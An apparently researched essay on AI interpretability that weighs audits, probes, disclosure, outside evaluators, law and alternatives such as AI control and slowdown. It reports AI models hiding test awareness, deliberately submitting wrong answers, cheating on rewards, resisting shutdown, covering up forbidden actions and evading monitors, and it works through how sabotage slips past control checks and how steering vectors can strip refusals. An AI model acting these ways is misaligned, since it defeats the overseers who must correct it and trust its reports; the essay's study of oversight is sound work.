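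The savings may matter more. Prasad and colleagues estimate that scoring the first 300 steps of training with Gemini would have cost about $344,000, whereas the probes cost about $3,800. If probes can replace expensive reviewers for other qualities that are hard to check, such as good judgement in research, developers could train models on many tasks that are now too expensive to grade. Nobody has shown that training with probes works for abilities the model doesn't already partly have.

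Interpretability has had some influence on architecture. The designers of H3, a 2022 language-model architecture, tested their ideas on small tasks, including one based on induction heads, a circuit that interpretability researchers had found in transformers. But H3 did not replace the transformer. Model editing is also at an early stage. McGrath says current techniques can shape fairly simple behaviours and rewire small circuits.

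Nanda is relatively relaxed about using a model's internals only to improve capabilities, such as writing tidier code, because he expects this to damage audits less than training against deception would. He may be right about audits, but this reasoning leaves out the harm that a more capable model could do if something else went wrong. Reducing false claims also improves safety and gives people a reason to trust the model with more important work.

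### When the net effect is positive

Whether audits reduce the number of harmful releases depends on how developers use them. Let A be the number of harmful models that developers would release without an audit, and B the number they would otherwise hold back but will release if an audit finds nothing. If the audit detects a share d of both groups and developers act on every finding, it prevents d × A harmful releases and adds (1 − d) × B. The total falls when

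d × A > (1 − d) × B

Suppose A is 20. If d is 50 per cent, audits help as long as B is also below 20. If training on the signal has reduced d to 25 per cent, audits help only if B is below about 7. The developers may not notice the drop, because a worse tool produces more clean results.

If interpretability work also makes models more capable, it has to prevent even more harmful releases to reduce total harm. For example, if it made each harmful release 10 per cent more damaging, the number of harmful releases would have to fall by more than about 9 per cent. The capability gains documented so far are probably too small and too specific to determine whether interpretability work reduces total harm, though that could change if it provided cheap reward signals for training models on many new tasks.

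The effect is most likely to be positive when developers have already planned a release and use audits to look for reasons to stop it, since B is then close to zero. It is most likely to be negative when a company has doubts about a model and treats a clean audit as permission to release it. Strict release rules could therefore backfire if a weak audit is enough to satisfy them, because more releases would depend on its result. Such rules should require developers to measure d on planted problems, using tools kept out of training, and to measure it again whenever they change their training methods.

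## What people outside the developers can see and check

A developer that knows how often its audits miss problems still has to decide whether to act on what they find and whether to tell anyone. Most of the harm from a bad release would fall on other people. Suppose an audit suggests a 10 per cent chance of a fault that would cost the developer $200 million and everyone else $1 billion, and that fixing it first would cost the developer $50 million in delay. The developer's own expected loss from releasing the model unfixed is $20 million, so it saves money by going ahead. The expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is $120 million, which is far more than the delay would cost. Customers and regulators who can see the audit can press the developer to wait. If only the developer can see it, everyone else has to rely on the developer to accept the cost of delay voluntarily.

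### Four kinds of openness

Outsiders can learn about a model's internals in four main ways, and each lets them check something different.

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can check | What they take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Published findings | Whether the conclusions follow from the results | That the results are accurate and complete |
| Tools, such as code and trained autoencoders | Whether the method works on models they can run | What the developer found in its own model |
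| Open weights | Claims about that model's internals | Where a behaviour came from, if the training data is secret |
| Access for chosen auditors | Claims within the agreed scope | That the auditors saw enough and could report it |

Published findings are the easiest evidence for a developer to provide, but also the easiest to select in the developer's favour. Suppose a company runs 20 independent checks for signs that its model is honest, and each has a 5 per cent chance of a favourable result by luck. The chance of at least one lucky result is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.95^20). A reader who sees only that result can't know about the other 19 checks. Anthropic's steering audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more convincing because it also reported results for the vectors that had no effect on misbehaviour and for the random features used as a control.

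Public tools give outsiders a better way to check. Anthropic released code and trained natural language autoencoders for open models, and arranged a demonstration on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can read the autoencoders' descriptions without owning the hardware needed to produce them. Users can compare each description with the text it came from and look for invented details. In one of Anthropic's examples, a description mentioned the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the text. Outsiders can measure how often this happens on the open models, but the rate for Claude may differ.

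The same limit applies to the Jacobian lens, the tool that lists words a model is ready to output. Neel Nanda independently reproduced some of Anthropic's findings, but he used an open-weight model. His reproduction is good evidence for the method, but it did not test any finding about Claude. To confirm that Claude Mythos 5.2's awareness of being tested was linked to its choices in 43 per cent of transcripts, an outsider would need the model's activations, the transcripts and the instructions Anthropic gave the judge.

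With open weights, outsiders can contradict a claim as well as repeat a method. Shone and Dunlap had the models, so they could show that "unlearning" had often hidden a model's knowledge rather than removed it. Amodei points out that many parts of interpretability research don't need huge computing resources, which makes it a natural subject for universities. But weights alone aren't always enough. When Anthropic investigated why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, the strongest evidence was the badly translated examples in its training data. Someone with only the weights could have suspected such a fault but not confirmed it.

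### What developers report about internals

According to Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company publishes a report called a system card with each model release. It also publishes a risk report every three to six months and separate reports on model behaviour in between. Anthropic's evidence about its models' internals has included the steering experiments on Sonnet 4.5 and the measurements of unspoken test awareness in Mythos 5.2.

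Outsiders have a harder time telling how much this evidence affects Anthropic's decisions. Help Net Security lists interpretability among the sources the company draws on for Mythos 5.2, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and external testing. This list does not show whether Anthropic would have reached a different conclusion without interpretability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low and refers readers to the August risk report for the argument.

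OpenAI's most detailed disclosures about GPT-6 Astra concern its behaviour and its written reasoning. They include unflattering results, such as how rarely a monitor caught Astra's deliberately wrong answers. A Google DeepMind research paper reports error rates for probes that read Gemini's activations and identifies the kinds of attack the probes tend to miss. These three bodies of evidence address different questions, so readers can't use them to rank the companies by how well each understands its models.

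A developer might also prefer to publish less. Anthropic's 43 per cent figure drew fair criticism, but a company that never looked for unspoken awareness would have had no figure to criticise. If readers treat every awkward disclosure as evidence of a worse model, they will encourage developers to stop looking, or at least to stop reporting what they find.

External testing provides some independent evidence, though testers often depend on what the developer gives them. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. In his review of the system card, Mowshowitz notes that METR had an early version, which was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR's summary also relied partly on Anthropic's reports of how the model did on internal research tasks. Using these reports was a reasonable way to judge whether the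 model could automate Anthropic's research, but it did not independently verify the results.

### Auditors inside OpenAI

In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a similar exercise that OpenAI ran earlier, from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent one researcher to examine how OpenAI monitors its agents. They had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They were accompanied on site, and the devices OpenAI issued them stayed in the building.

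METR and Redwood found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. METR and Redwood could not disclose what it had removed on their own. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this, so the public has only OpenAI's word for it.

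In November OpenAI announced longer arrangements with four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering access to source code, training data, monitoring systems and model checkpoints (copies saved during training), depending on the evaluation. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

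| Organisation | What it examines | What the public will get |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Two reports, with confidential details removed |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Findings, with confidential details removed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Findings, but no results about models used only inside OpenAI |
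| Goodfire | Model internals during training | Some findings as the work progresses |

Apollo's terms are better than those of the summer exercise. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish something it learned only from talking to an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so, which lets readers know that something is missing.

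Critics say this is still far from what Altman promised. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that none of the four organisations has access to Slack, where OpenAI's employees talk to each other, and that only two seem able to talk to employees. Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance. The engagements are also short. Apollo will have six people there for four months, and Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. Mowshowitz adds that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

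OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that auditors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. AI companies also worry that outside evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. That is a good reason to have strict confidentiality rules and remove some details before publication, but a weaker reason to keep auditors away from internal conversations, because employees who see them can also leave for a rival.

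Auditors depend on a developer's employees to point out what they have overlooked, so formal access is less useful if employees are afraid to talk. OpenAI dismissed three safety employees around the start of October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, coordinated OpenAI's work with METR, and Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* quotes him as saying he was told he was fired for the way he communicated with METR. OpenAI says the three mishandled sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Whoever is right, other employees may now say less to auditors.

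Auditors also need to choose what they look at. Suppose 2 per cent of a model's 10,000 transcripts show misconduct. An auditor who reads 150 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that does (1 − 0.98^150). If the developer picks the 150, the sample may contain none. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, which is valuable. But OpenAI and METR agreed on the run first, and METR had proposed a much broader survey of misalignment.

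Of the four assessments, only Goodfire's concentrates on model internals, and its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work. The assessment may well help OpenAI catch problems, but the public will have trouble judging the results unless Goodfire also publishes its methods and failures. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, distinguishes between checking how a developer carried out its assessment and testing the model with independent methods. Both would be useful for interpretability, because repeating an analysis can expose mistakes in how it was done, and using a different tool can expose errors built into the first one.

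### What the law requires

In April 2025, Amodei proposed that AI companies disclose how they use interpretability to test models before release. He opposed requiring companies to scan their models, but he thought disclosure would help them learn from each other and show the public which of them behaved more responsibly.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how far outside evaluators took part. But the law does not single out interpretability, so a developer can comply without saying whether it looked inside the model. In a reply to critics that Mowshowitz reproduces, Amodei says Anthropic played a key role in SB 53 and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. New York's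 RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

The wording of the European Union's AI Act sounds closer to interpretability. Article 13 requires high-risk systems, such as those that assess borrowers or job applicants, to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. Developers must supply instructions covering matters such as accuracy, known risks and human oversight. A bank could use these instructions to decide how far to trust a credit score without anyone knowing what the model's activations mean. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others.

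Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The organisation that made the decision has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This provides explainability rather than interpretability. A rejected borrower might learn that the bank relied on a score and that her income counted against her, which would help her to appeal. But neither she nor the bank would learn from the explanation whether the model had an undiscovered fault.

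The Act also lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model and request access to it, including its source code. The Commission could therefore examine the model's internals, though the Act doesn't make this routine. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 acknowledges that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output. It recommends a government research programme on interpretability but puts no duty on developers.

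None of these measures requires anyone to examine a model's internals before release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses the California law and the EU Act, covers models the company has released and, in some cases, models it uses only internally. The independent assessments OpenAI announced in November go further, but OpenAI links them to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary.

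A law that only required developers to use interpretability would achieve little, because they could comply by running a single easy probe. Amodei's idea of mandatory disclosure is more promising if the law requires developers to report which tools they used, how often those tools detected planted problems, and whether the results changed a decision. Outsiders could then compare developers, but they would still need auditors to check that the reports were true.

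Federal legislation could also weaken what the states have done. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in 2026 would have overridden parts of state law. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than a competing federal bill in some ways, weaker in others, and not clearly better than passing nothing. Amodei has accepted that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

### Whether to publish interpretability research

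The best argument for publishing interpretability research is that other people can find its mistakes. Sparse autoencoders looked promising until researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere compared them with simple probes and published disappointing results. If those results had stayed private, other companies might have kept relying on the method for detection. Publication also helps small developers, who may have dangerous models but no interpretability team, and it lets people with no commercial interest test commercial developers' claims.

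But some interpretability findings could help attackers. Anyone with an open-weight model can subtract a steering vector as easily as Anthropic can, and might do so to suppress its refusals of harmful requests. Published descriptions of a monitor can also end up in training data and help models evade it. Developers might use the same research to build more capable models, although the documented gains so far are small.

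These objections apply more to some details than to others. Google DeepMind's paper on Gemini reports that its probe misses many requests disguised as stories. Attackers could have discovered this by trying a few, but other companies that use probes could not easily have learned the same thing about their own defences without doing the research. The objections apply more strongly to the exact weights and threshold of a working probe, because an attacker could use them to test disguises privately until one got through, and other researchers could check the method without them.

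Developers can publish the method and its error rates, and show the sensitive settings only to auditors. Anthropic took a similar approach in its October report on unintended actions by Claude. The company described what the model had done, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website, but withheld the names of the organisations affected to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It also notified the government agencies involved.

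When a company withholds details of its methods, even for a good reason, outsiders have more difficulty checking its claims. If it says that a secret probe catches 95 per cent of lies, they can't tell whether the lies in the test were easy or hard to detect. Publishing the test data, or letting an independent group run the probe on the group's own data, would answer much of that question without revealing how the probe works.

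### OpenAI's talks with Goodfire

A company may also keep a method secret because it is valuable. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported in November 2026 that Altman and other OpenAI leaders had spoken with Goodfire several times that summer about a possible acquisition or partnership, while OpenAI staff were trying to understand how the company's AI had caused security breaches. Altman was particularly interested in Nick Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*.

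The proposed price for Goodfire was more than four times its February valuation of $1.25 billion. *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays a report that the talks failed because Goodfire's managers thought the company might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and sold its technology to several developers. Goodfire is instead sending researchers to OpenAI, where they will have deep access to the models' internal signals during training and look for problems that ordinary monitoring may miss.

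If OpenAI had bought Goodfire, OpenAI's models might have become safer, because Goodfire's researchers could have worked with them for years, with fewer restrictions on what they saw. But other developers might have lost access to Goodfire's tools. Suppose a tool that every developer can buy catches half of the harmful models that other tests miss. If one developer owned the tool and adapted it to its own models, it would catch three-quarters of that developer's harmful models that other tests miss, but none of anyone else's. If developers always act on the findings, exclusive ownership prevents more harm only if the owner's models would otherwise cause more than two-thirds of the harm from models that other tests miss (0.75 × 2/3 = 0.5).

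The public would also have lost a possible independent check on OpenAI, since Goodfire's findings would have become OpenAI's own. Goodfire can still have conflicts of interest as an independent company. Its *Announcing our $50M Series A* names Anthropic as an investor, though IT之家 puts Anthropic's stake at only $1 million. A supplier that hopes to sell to OpenAI also has a reason not to embarrass it. Outsiders would have more reason to trust Goodfire's assessment if its contract guaranteed the right to publish unfavourable findings, as Apollo's terms largely do.

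## Weighing interpretability against other safety work

A developer that pays Goodfire to study its models could spend the same money on better tests, stronger computer security or a longer wait before release. A charity that funds AI safety has a similar choice. Most people who argue about interpretability accept that understanding models would help, but they disagree about how much it would help compared with other uses of the same money and people.

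### What to compare

The main options reduce harm in different ways.

| Work | How it reduces harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural testing | Finds harmful models before release | Models can recognise tests |
| Alignment training | Makes fewer models harmful | May teach a model to hide bad behaviour |
| Containment | Limits what a harmful model can reach | A capable model may break out |
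| Security | Stops thieves from copying a model and removing its safeguards | Does little about a model its own developer has misjudged |
| Slower development | Gives all the other work more time | Rivals may not slow down |
| Interpretability | Finds problems that the tests miss | The tools make errors, often at an unknown rate |

A developer can compare safety options by how much risk each removes for its cost. Suppose a release has a 2 per cent chance of causing $1 billion of damage, which is an expected loss of $20 million. For $3 million, an interpretability team would catch a quarter of the harmful models that get past the tests, saving $5 million on average. Better containment, also for $3 million, would halve the damage and save $10 million, so the developer should start with containment. The remaining expected loss would then be $10 million, and the interpretability team would save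 only $2.5 million, less than it costs.

The order reverses if the model is good at breaking out of containment. If containment reduced the damage by only a tenth, it would save $2 million and not be worth buying, while the interpretability team would be. A developer therefore can't rely on a single ranking of its options as its models improve.

Timing matters too, because a method that arrives after the dangerous models can't help with them. An ambitious project might have a 10 per cent chance of removing 80 per cent of the risk, and a modest one a 60 per cent chance of removing 10 per cent. On average, the ambitious project would remove 8 per cent of the risk and the modest one 6 per cent. If the ambitious project had only an even chance of finishing in time, its average would fall to 4 per cent. Slowing AI development would improve that chance, so people who want deep understanding have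 a particular reason to favour a slowdown.

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind has come to prefer more modest projects. After interviewing him in July 2025, the podcast host Robert Wiblin described this as a shift from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

A researcher also tends to add more where few others are working. Developers therefore have a reason to study their own unreleased models, which nobody else can examine without permission. They can more easily leave inventing general methods to universities and other companies. Funders, by contrast, may do the most good by paying for methods that anyone can use.

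### When two checks miss the same models

A new check adds less protection if it fails in the same cases as the checks a developer already has. Suppose a behavioural test and an interpretability tool each miss 20 per cent of harmful models. Out of 50 harmful models, the test misses 10. If the tool's errors are unrelated to the test's, the tool misses 2 of those 10, so 4 per cent of the harmful models get past both. But models that get past the test may also tend to get past the tool. If the tool misses 8 of the 10, then 16 per cent get past both.

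In general,

share that both miss = m × s

where m is the share of harmful models that the test misses, and s is the share of those that the tool misses too.

This is a good argument for using a different kind of check, even a fairly crude one. A tool that missed 60 per cent of harmful models, but whose errors were independent of the test's, would leave 12 per cent undetected, compared with 16 per cent for the more accurate tool whose errors overlap with the test's. Improving the test alone until it missed 15 per cent would also be better than adding the overlapping tool.

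Independent checks also produce more false alarms between them. If the test and the tool each wrongly flag 5 per cent of harmless models, and do so independently, at least one of them will flag 9.75 per cent, and someone has to investigate those alarms.

Some evidence suggests that reading a model's activations reveals things that reading its written reasoning does not. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports on 16 evaluations in which Anthropic used natural language autoencoders. In 10 of them, the model was measured as recognising the test more than 5 per cent of the time, while in most evaluations it almost never said so. But recognising a test is not itself harmful, so this doesn't show that the autoencoders would catch harmful models that other checks miss.

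Interpretability and behavioural tests also share the assumption that test prompts will trigger the faults auditors are looking for. Auditors usually collect activations while the model responds to these prompts. If a model would plan a theft only when it had access to a real bank account, the plan would not appear in its test answers or in its activations during the test. Reading activations while people use the model would avoid this problem, but auditors would find some faults only after release.

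Developers can estimate s by planting problems in models and counting how many of the test's misses the tool catches. They need many planted problems to get a precise estimate. If the test misses 20 and the tool catches 4 of those, s could be from about 6 to 44 per cent.

### Two critiques of the field

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie went through Nanda's long list of ways interpretability might reduce risk and rejected most of them. Segerie's general complaint was that people expected one kind of research to serve many separate aims, when work designed for each aim would serve it better.

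He especially doubted that interpretability could detect deception or help predict future systems, because researchers mostly used it to explain behaviour they had already seen. He also worried that successful research would make AI more capable. He admitted that he had deliberately leaned towards overstating his claims so that readers would argue about specific points.

Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, thought this was the wrong way to judge new science, because a breakthrough opens up possibilities that people can hardly imagine beforehand. Another reader complained under the post that Segerie had listed alternatives without showing that they were valuable. This is a serious gap in an argument about priorities, since showing that the case for interpretability is weak doesn't show that anything else is worth doing instead. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* adds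 that a critique this broad has to show that interpretability would make no noticeable difference to safety in the vast majority of possible futures, which would be hard to do.

Segerie's doubts have only partly held up. He might not have expected that steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release would help Anthropic interpret a test result in time to inform a decision. He still looks largely right about detecting deception, since Anthropic's auditing agent usually failed to find a planted aim without the training data.

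In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and the writer Laura Hiscott make a narrower argument against trying to explain a model from its smallest parts up. They compare a neural network to the weather, which meteorologists forecast without tracing every molecule. They also point out that people often can't explain their own decisions. A driver who picks one parking space over the one next to it may be responding to dozens of things she never consciously noticed.

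Their more precise argument is that an advanced model is too large to be captured by an explanation a person can keep in mind. The model's weights take up terabytes, while such an explanation is perhaps a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte. The explanation would have to be a billion times smaller than the model. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, nobody would have needed such a large model.

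This argument is convincing about understanding a whole model at once, but auditors usually want a more specific answer. When Anthropic's researchers investigated why Claude Opus 4.6 answered English questions in Russian, they found that the cause was badly translated training data, which can be explained in a sentence. Similarly, engineers can look up the part of an airliner that failed even though nobody can keep the full design in mind.

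Hendrycks and Hiscott are more convincing when they say that simple explanations leave out unusual cases. Much of a model's complexity handles situations that no simple rule covers, and the risks are often in those situations.

They also criticise the field's record:

- Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that a model supposedly relied on. One type of map hardly changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random numbers.
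- Researchers found a clear pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in BERT, an early language model. The pattern disappeared when they used a different collection of sentences.
- Google DeepMind spent months finding the parts of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that were involved in one task. The explanation worked less well after a slight change in the format of the questions.

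Hendrycks and Hiscott cite sparse autoencoders as another disappointment, call the returns on interpretability research "roughly nonexistent", and want the field to have fewer resources. If techniques such as linear probes count as interpretability, that judgment was too harsh even in May 2025, and it is harder to defend now that Google and Anthropic use probes in their products.

But Hendrycks and Hiscott would not count probes as a success for the approach they criticise. They recommend a "top-down" approach called representation engineering, which finds and changes patterns across many neurons without explaining how the individual neurons produce them. Most practical successes so far, including probes and steering, are much closer to this than to reverse engineering. Hendrycks has worked on representation engineering, so he is not a neutral judge of it. He and Hiscott also cite its use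 in making models unlearn dangerous knowledge, but Shone and Dunlap's results give reason to doubt such claims.

Someone who accepts the whole critique could therefore still put substantial resources into white-box methods, because the critique is mainly a reason not to rely on a complete explanation arriving in time.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion about complete explanations. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to "pragmatic interpretability". The team was disappointed by the progress of ambitious work, including its own. It also thought most existing techniques worked poorly on the behaviour that now matters most, that of large models doing complicated tasks with long chains of thought.

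The team now starts with a goal that would help make powerful AI safe, then chooses a proxy task, a smaller problem with a measurable result that should show whether the research is making progress. A proxy task might be to find a hidden goal that researchers have planted in a model, or to predict which changes to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. Researchers try simple methods first, even if these don't involve the model's internals.

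The team's experience with sparse autoencoders helps explain the change. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged progress by how accurately they rebuilt activations from a few features. The accuracy improved, but nobody knew how much accuracy a useful tool needed. The team learned far more from comparing the autoencoders with linear probes on a practical task.

A proxy task can also mislead. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* objects that the team doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a task had stopped tracking the goal behind it. For instance, a tool might get better at finding planted aims by learning to recognise traces of the planting. Its score would rise even if it got no better at finding aims that arise by accident.

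Another problem with judging each tool by whether it beats a simple method is that a tool with worse results on its own may still catch cases the better method misses, as the overlapping errors showed. A developer choosing between tools should measure what each adds to the checks already in use.

Ngo had a more basic objection. He thinks that people who always ask how their research will have an impact are less likely to make important discoveries, which often come from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, and would have done worse if they had considered only plans likely to work within ten years. Ngo fears that a generation of safety researchers has settled for small improvements and no longer hopes to understand intelligence well enough to solve the problem. He added that he was mainly complaining about other parts of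 the field, which he considered less principled than pragmatic interpretability.

One researcher replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements, and that many people sincerely expect these to reduce the risk a lot. Another asked whether curiosity had driven much of the AI progress that created the danger. Ngo answered that deep learning succeeded because researchers gave up on understanding in favour of results that were easier to measure.

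Newton and Darwin are also a biased sample, because we don't remember the curious people whose work led nowhere. Still, Ngo has a good point for funders, who can afford to support a few researchers without asking for results within a year or two. The point is less relevant to a developer deciding whether to release a model next month. The DeepMind team doesn't claim that ambitious work should stop, so the disagreement is mostly about how many people should do it.

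### Safeguards that work whatever a model wants

Some researchers think developers should rely less on determining a model's goals. In their approach, called AI control, they assume that the model might be trying to cause harm and look for safeguards that would work anyway. Redwood Research, one of the groups that examined OpenAI's monitoring, helped develop this approach. In a typical setup, a weaker but more trusted model reads everything a stronger one does and passes the most suspicious actions to a person.

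Such checks don't have to be very accurate if the harm takes many steps. Suppose an agent has to slip 20 pieces of sabotage into a company's code to do serious damage, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being caught. The agent has about a 12 per cent chance of getting all of them through (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). If one piece were enough, its chance would be 90 per cent. The 12 per cent figure assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent. An agent that found a kind of sabotage they always miss could use it 20 times.

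Control is attractive because developers can use it now, without a scientific breakthrough. Redwood's Buck Shlegeris says he spends most of his time on measures cheap enough for companies to adopt on a small safety budget. Ngo cites this as an example of the lowered ambitions he regrets, though Shlegeris could reasonably reply that companies often have small safety budgets.

Control becomes harder as models get better at evading monitors. The weaknesses that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI showed that it also depends on careful engineering. Even when a monitor catches an agent doing something harmful, the developer has to find out why the agent did it, or the next version may do the same thing.

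### Better training or a slower pace

The most direct solution would be to train models without harmful goals. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, helped invent the usual method of training models on human preferences. But in lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), he argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. He thinks no available fix is reliable yet.

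If Christiano is right, developers can't judge alignment training only by whether the bad behaviour disappears. Interpretability tools that they keep out of training could provide a separate check, so interpretability is more valuable alongside alignment training than as a replacement for it.

Christiano thinks AI companies should probably slow down now, while they develop the security, governance and risk management they would need to stop later. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly even if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. This is one expert's judgement and nobody can check it, but even a much lower chance would justify an expensive delay.

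Slowing down is the only option that doesn't require anyone to know which safety method will work. Its benefit depends on what people do with the extra time. It is also hard for one company to do alone, because a careful developer that falls behind may leave a less careful one in the lead. A funder might therefore achieve more by supporting the international agreements and shared standards that Christiano also calls for than by paying for any single technical method.

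### Anthropic's new priorities

A year after Google DeepMind, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to aim mainly for a full understanding of neural networks, which it pursued by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has moved towards work that it expects to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

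Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new needs than with disappointment. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read the written reasoning may miss more. Developing monitors that read activations is therefore more urgent.

AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Developers have to find the causes and explain them to the public. This often requires finding out what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or which details of its situation influenced it. Lindsey's team has worked on several such investigations, including one into an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK AI Security Institute. The team also wants to predict how training will affect the alignment of future models.

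Anthropic's team still does basic research on how models think and generalise, but it no longer concentrates on breaking them into their smallest parts. Anthropic has also changed how soon it expects results from this research.

The change is good evidence about which kind of interpretability looks most promising, because researchers who have spent years on an ambitious programme have reasons to keep defending it. But the judgements of Anthropic and Google DeepMind aren't independent, since both teams have seen many of the same results. The change also doesn't show that interpretability is a better investment than containment or testing, because Lindsey is explaining how an interpretability team should spend its time, not how large the team should be.

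### People and money

The figures on the size of the field are too rough to calculate how much risk each dollar removes. In his interview with Wiblin, Nanda put the field at "a couple of hundred people" in July 2025. Five years earlier it had been a handful. Hendrycks and Hiscott mention millions of dollars of spending over about 15 years but don't give a total. The $150 million that Goodfire raised in February 2026 also pays for commercial products. None of these figures shows how much computing power the research uses or how much of the work is mainly about safety.

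Nanda thinks mechanistic interpretability is probably too popular compared with other alignment research, though he says it still needs people. He is considering where one more researcher would help most. Even if interpretability as a whole is worth more than, say, containment research, that person might achieve more in containment if fewer people work on it.

The changes at Google DeepMind and Anthropic complicate this advice. If two well-known teams work less on reverse engineering, other people's work on it is less likely to duplicate theirs. Cammarata at Goodfire argues that AI agents can now run many experiments on a network's neurons, which could make such work much faster. A funder should be careful about the excitement that followed his essay. In *I Can See Everything*, Mowshowitz quotes an observer who noticed that the wildest praise came from OpenAI staff outside interpretability,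 while specialists such as Leo Gao were calmer.

The opposite argument is that funders should wait to invest in a field with few results until researchers know more. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts of Stanford University accepts that it may be reasonable to avoid investing too much in any one kind of interpretability, but says that if he held this view, he would hope somebody else was taking the opposite one. One funder can sensibly wait, but if every funder does, researchers won't learn more.

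### What a developer without an interpretability team can do

Some investigations that seem to require interpretability turn out not to. Nanda's team looked into reports that a model had interfered with attempts to shut it down, which sounded like self-preservation. Before using any interpretability tools, one of his colleagues read the model's chain of thought. The model had been told to solve ten maths problems, and it reasoned that a shutdown would stop it from finishing them and that the shutdown script might be part of the puzzle.

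The team tested this explanation by changing the prompt. The model stopped resisting when the team told it either that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task or that another model would finish the problems. The test didn't require examining activations, and Nanda says anyone could do similar research on open models. But the method depends on the model writing down its reasons, and developers can rely on that less than they could in 2025.

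A developer can also edit a model's written reasoning. The Decoder describes a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research found that models acted covertly more often when remarks about being tested were removed from their reasoning, and less often when such remarks were added. Like steering, this is a causal test, but it requires only the ability to change the text that the model continues from. It can't remove a suspicion that the model never writes down.

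Comparing a model's reasoning with its actions takes even less effort. In one case from the same study, a model listed all ten correct answers to a question in its reasoning but submitted only five, two of which it had changed to wrong ones. A program that compared the two lists would have caught the discrepancy.

If the developer has the model's weights, an engineer can train a linear probe for a known problem without a research team. Most of the work is collecting good examples and testing the probe on unfamiliar ones. For anything more ambitious, the developer can hire specialists, as OpenAI has done with Goodfire, and should agree in advance on what would delay a release.

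Many companies rent access to someone else's model and can't see its activations. They can ask the supplier which problems it audits for and how often its audits miss problems planted as a test. They can also limit the damage the model could do, for example by not letting it send payments or delete records without a person's approval. In most such companies, an engineer who restricts those permissions will probably reduce risk more than a newly hired interpretability researcher would.
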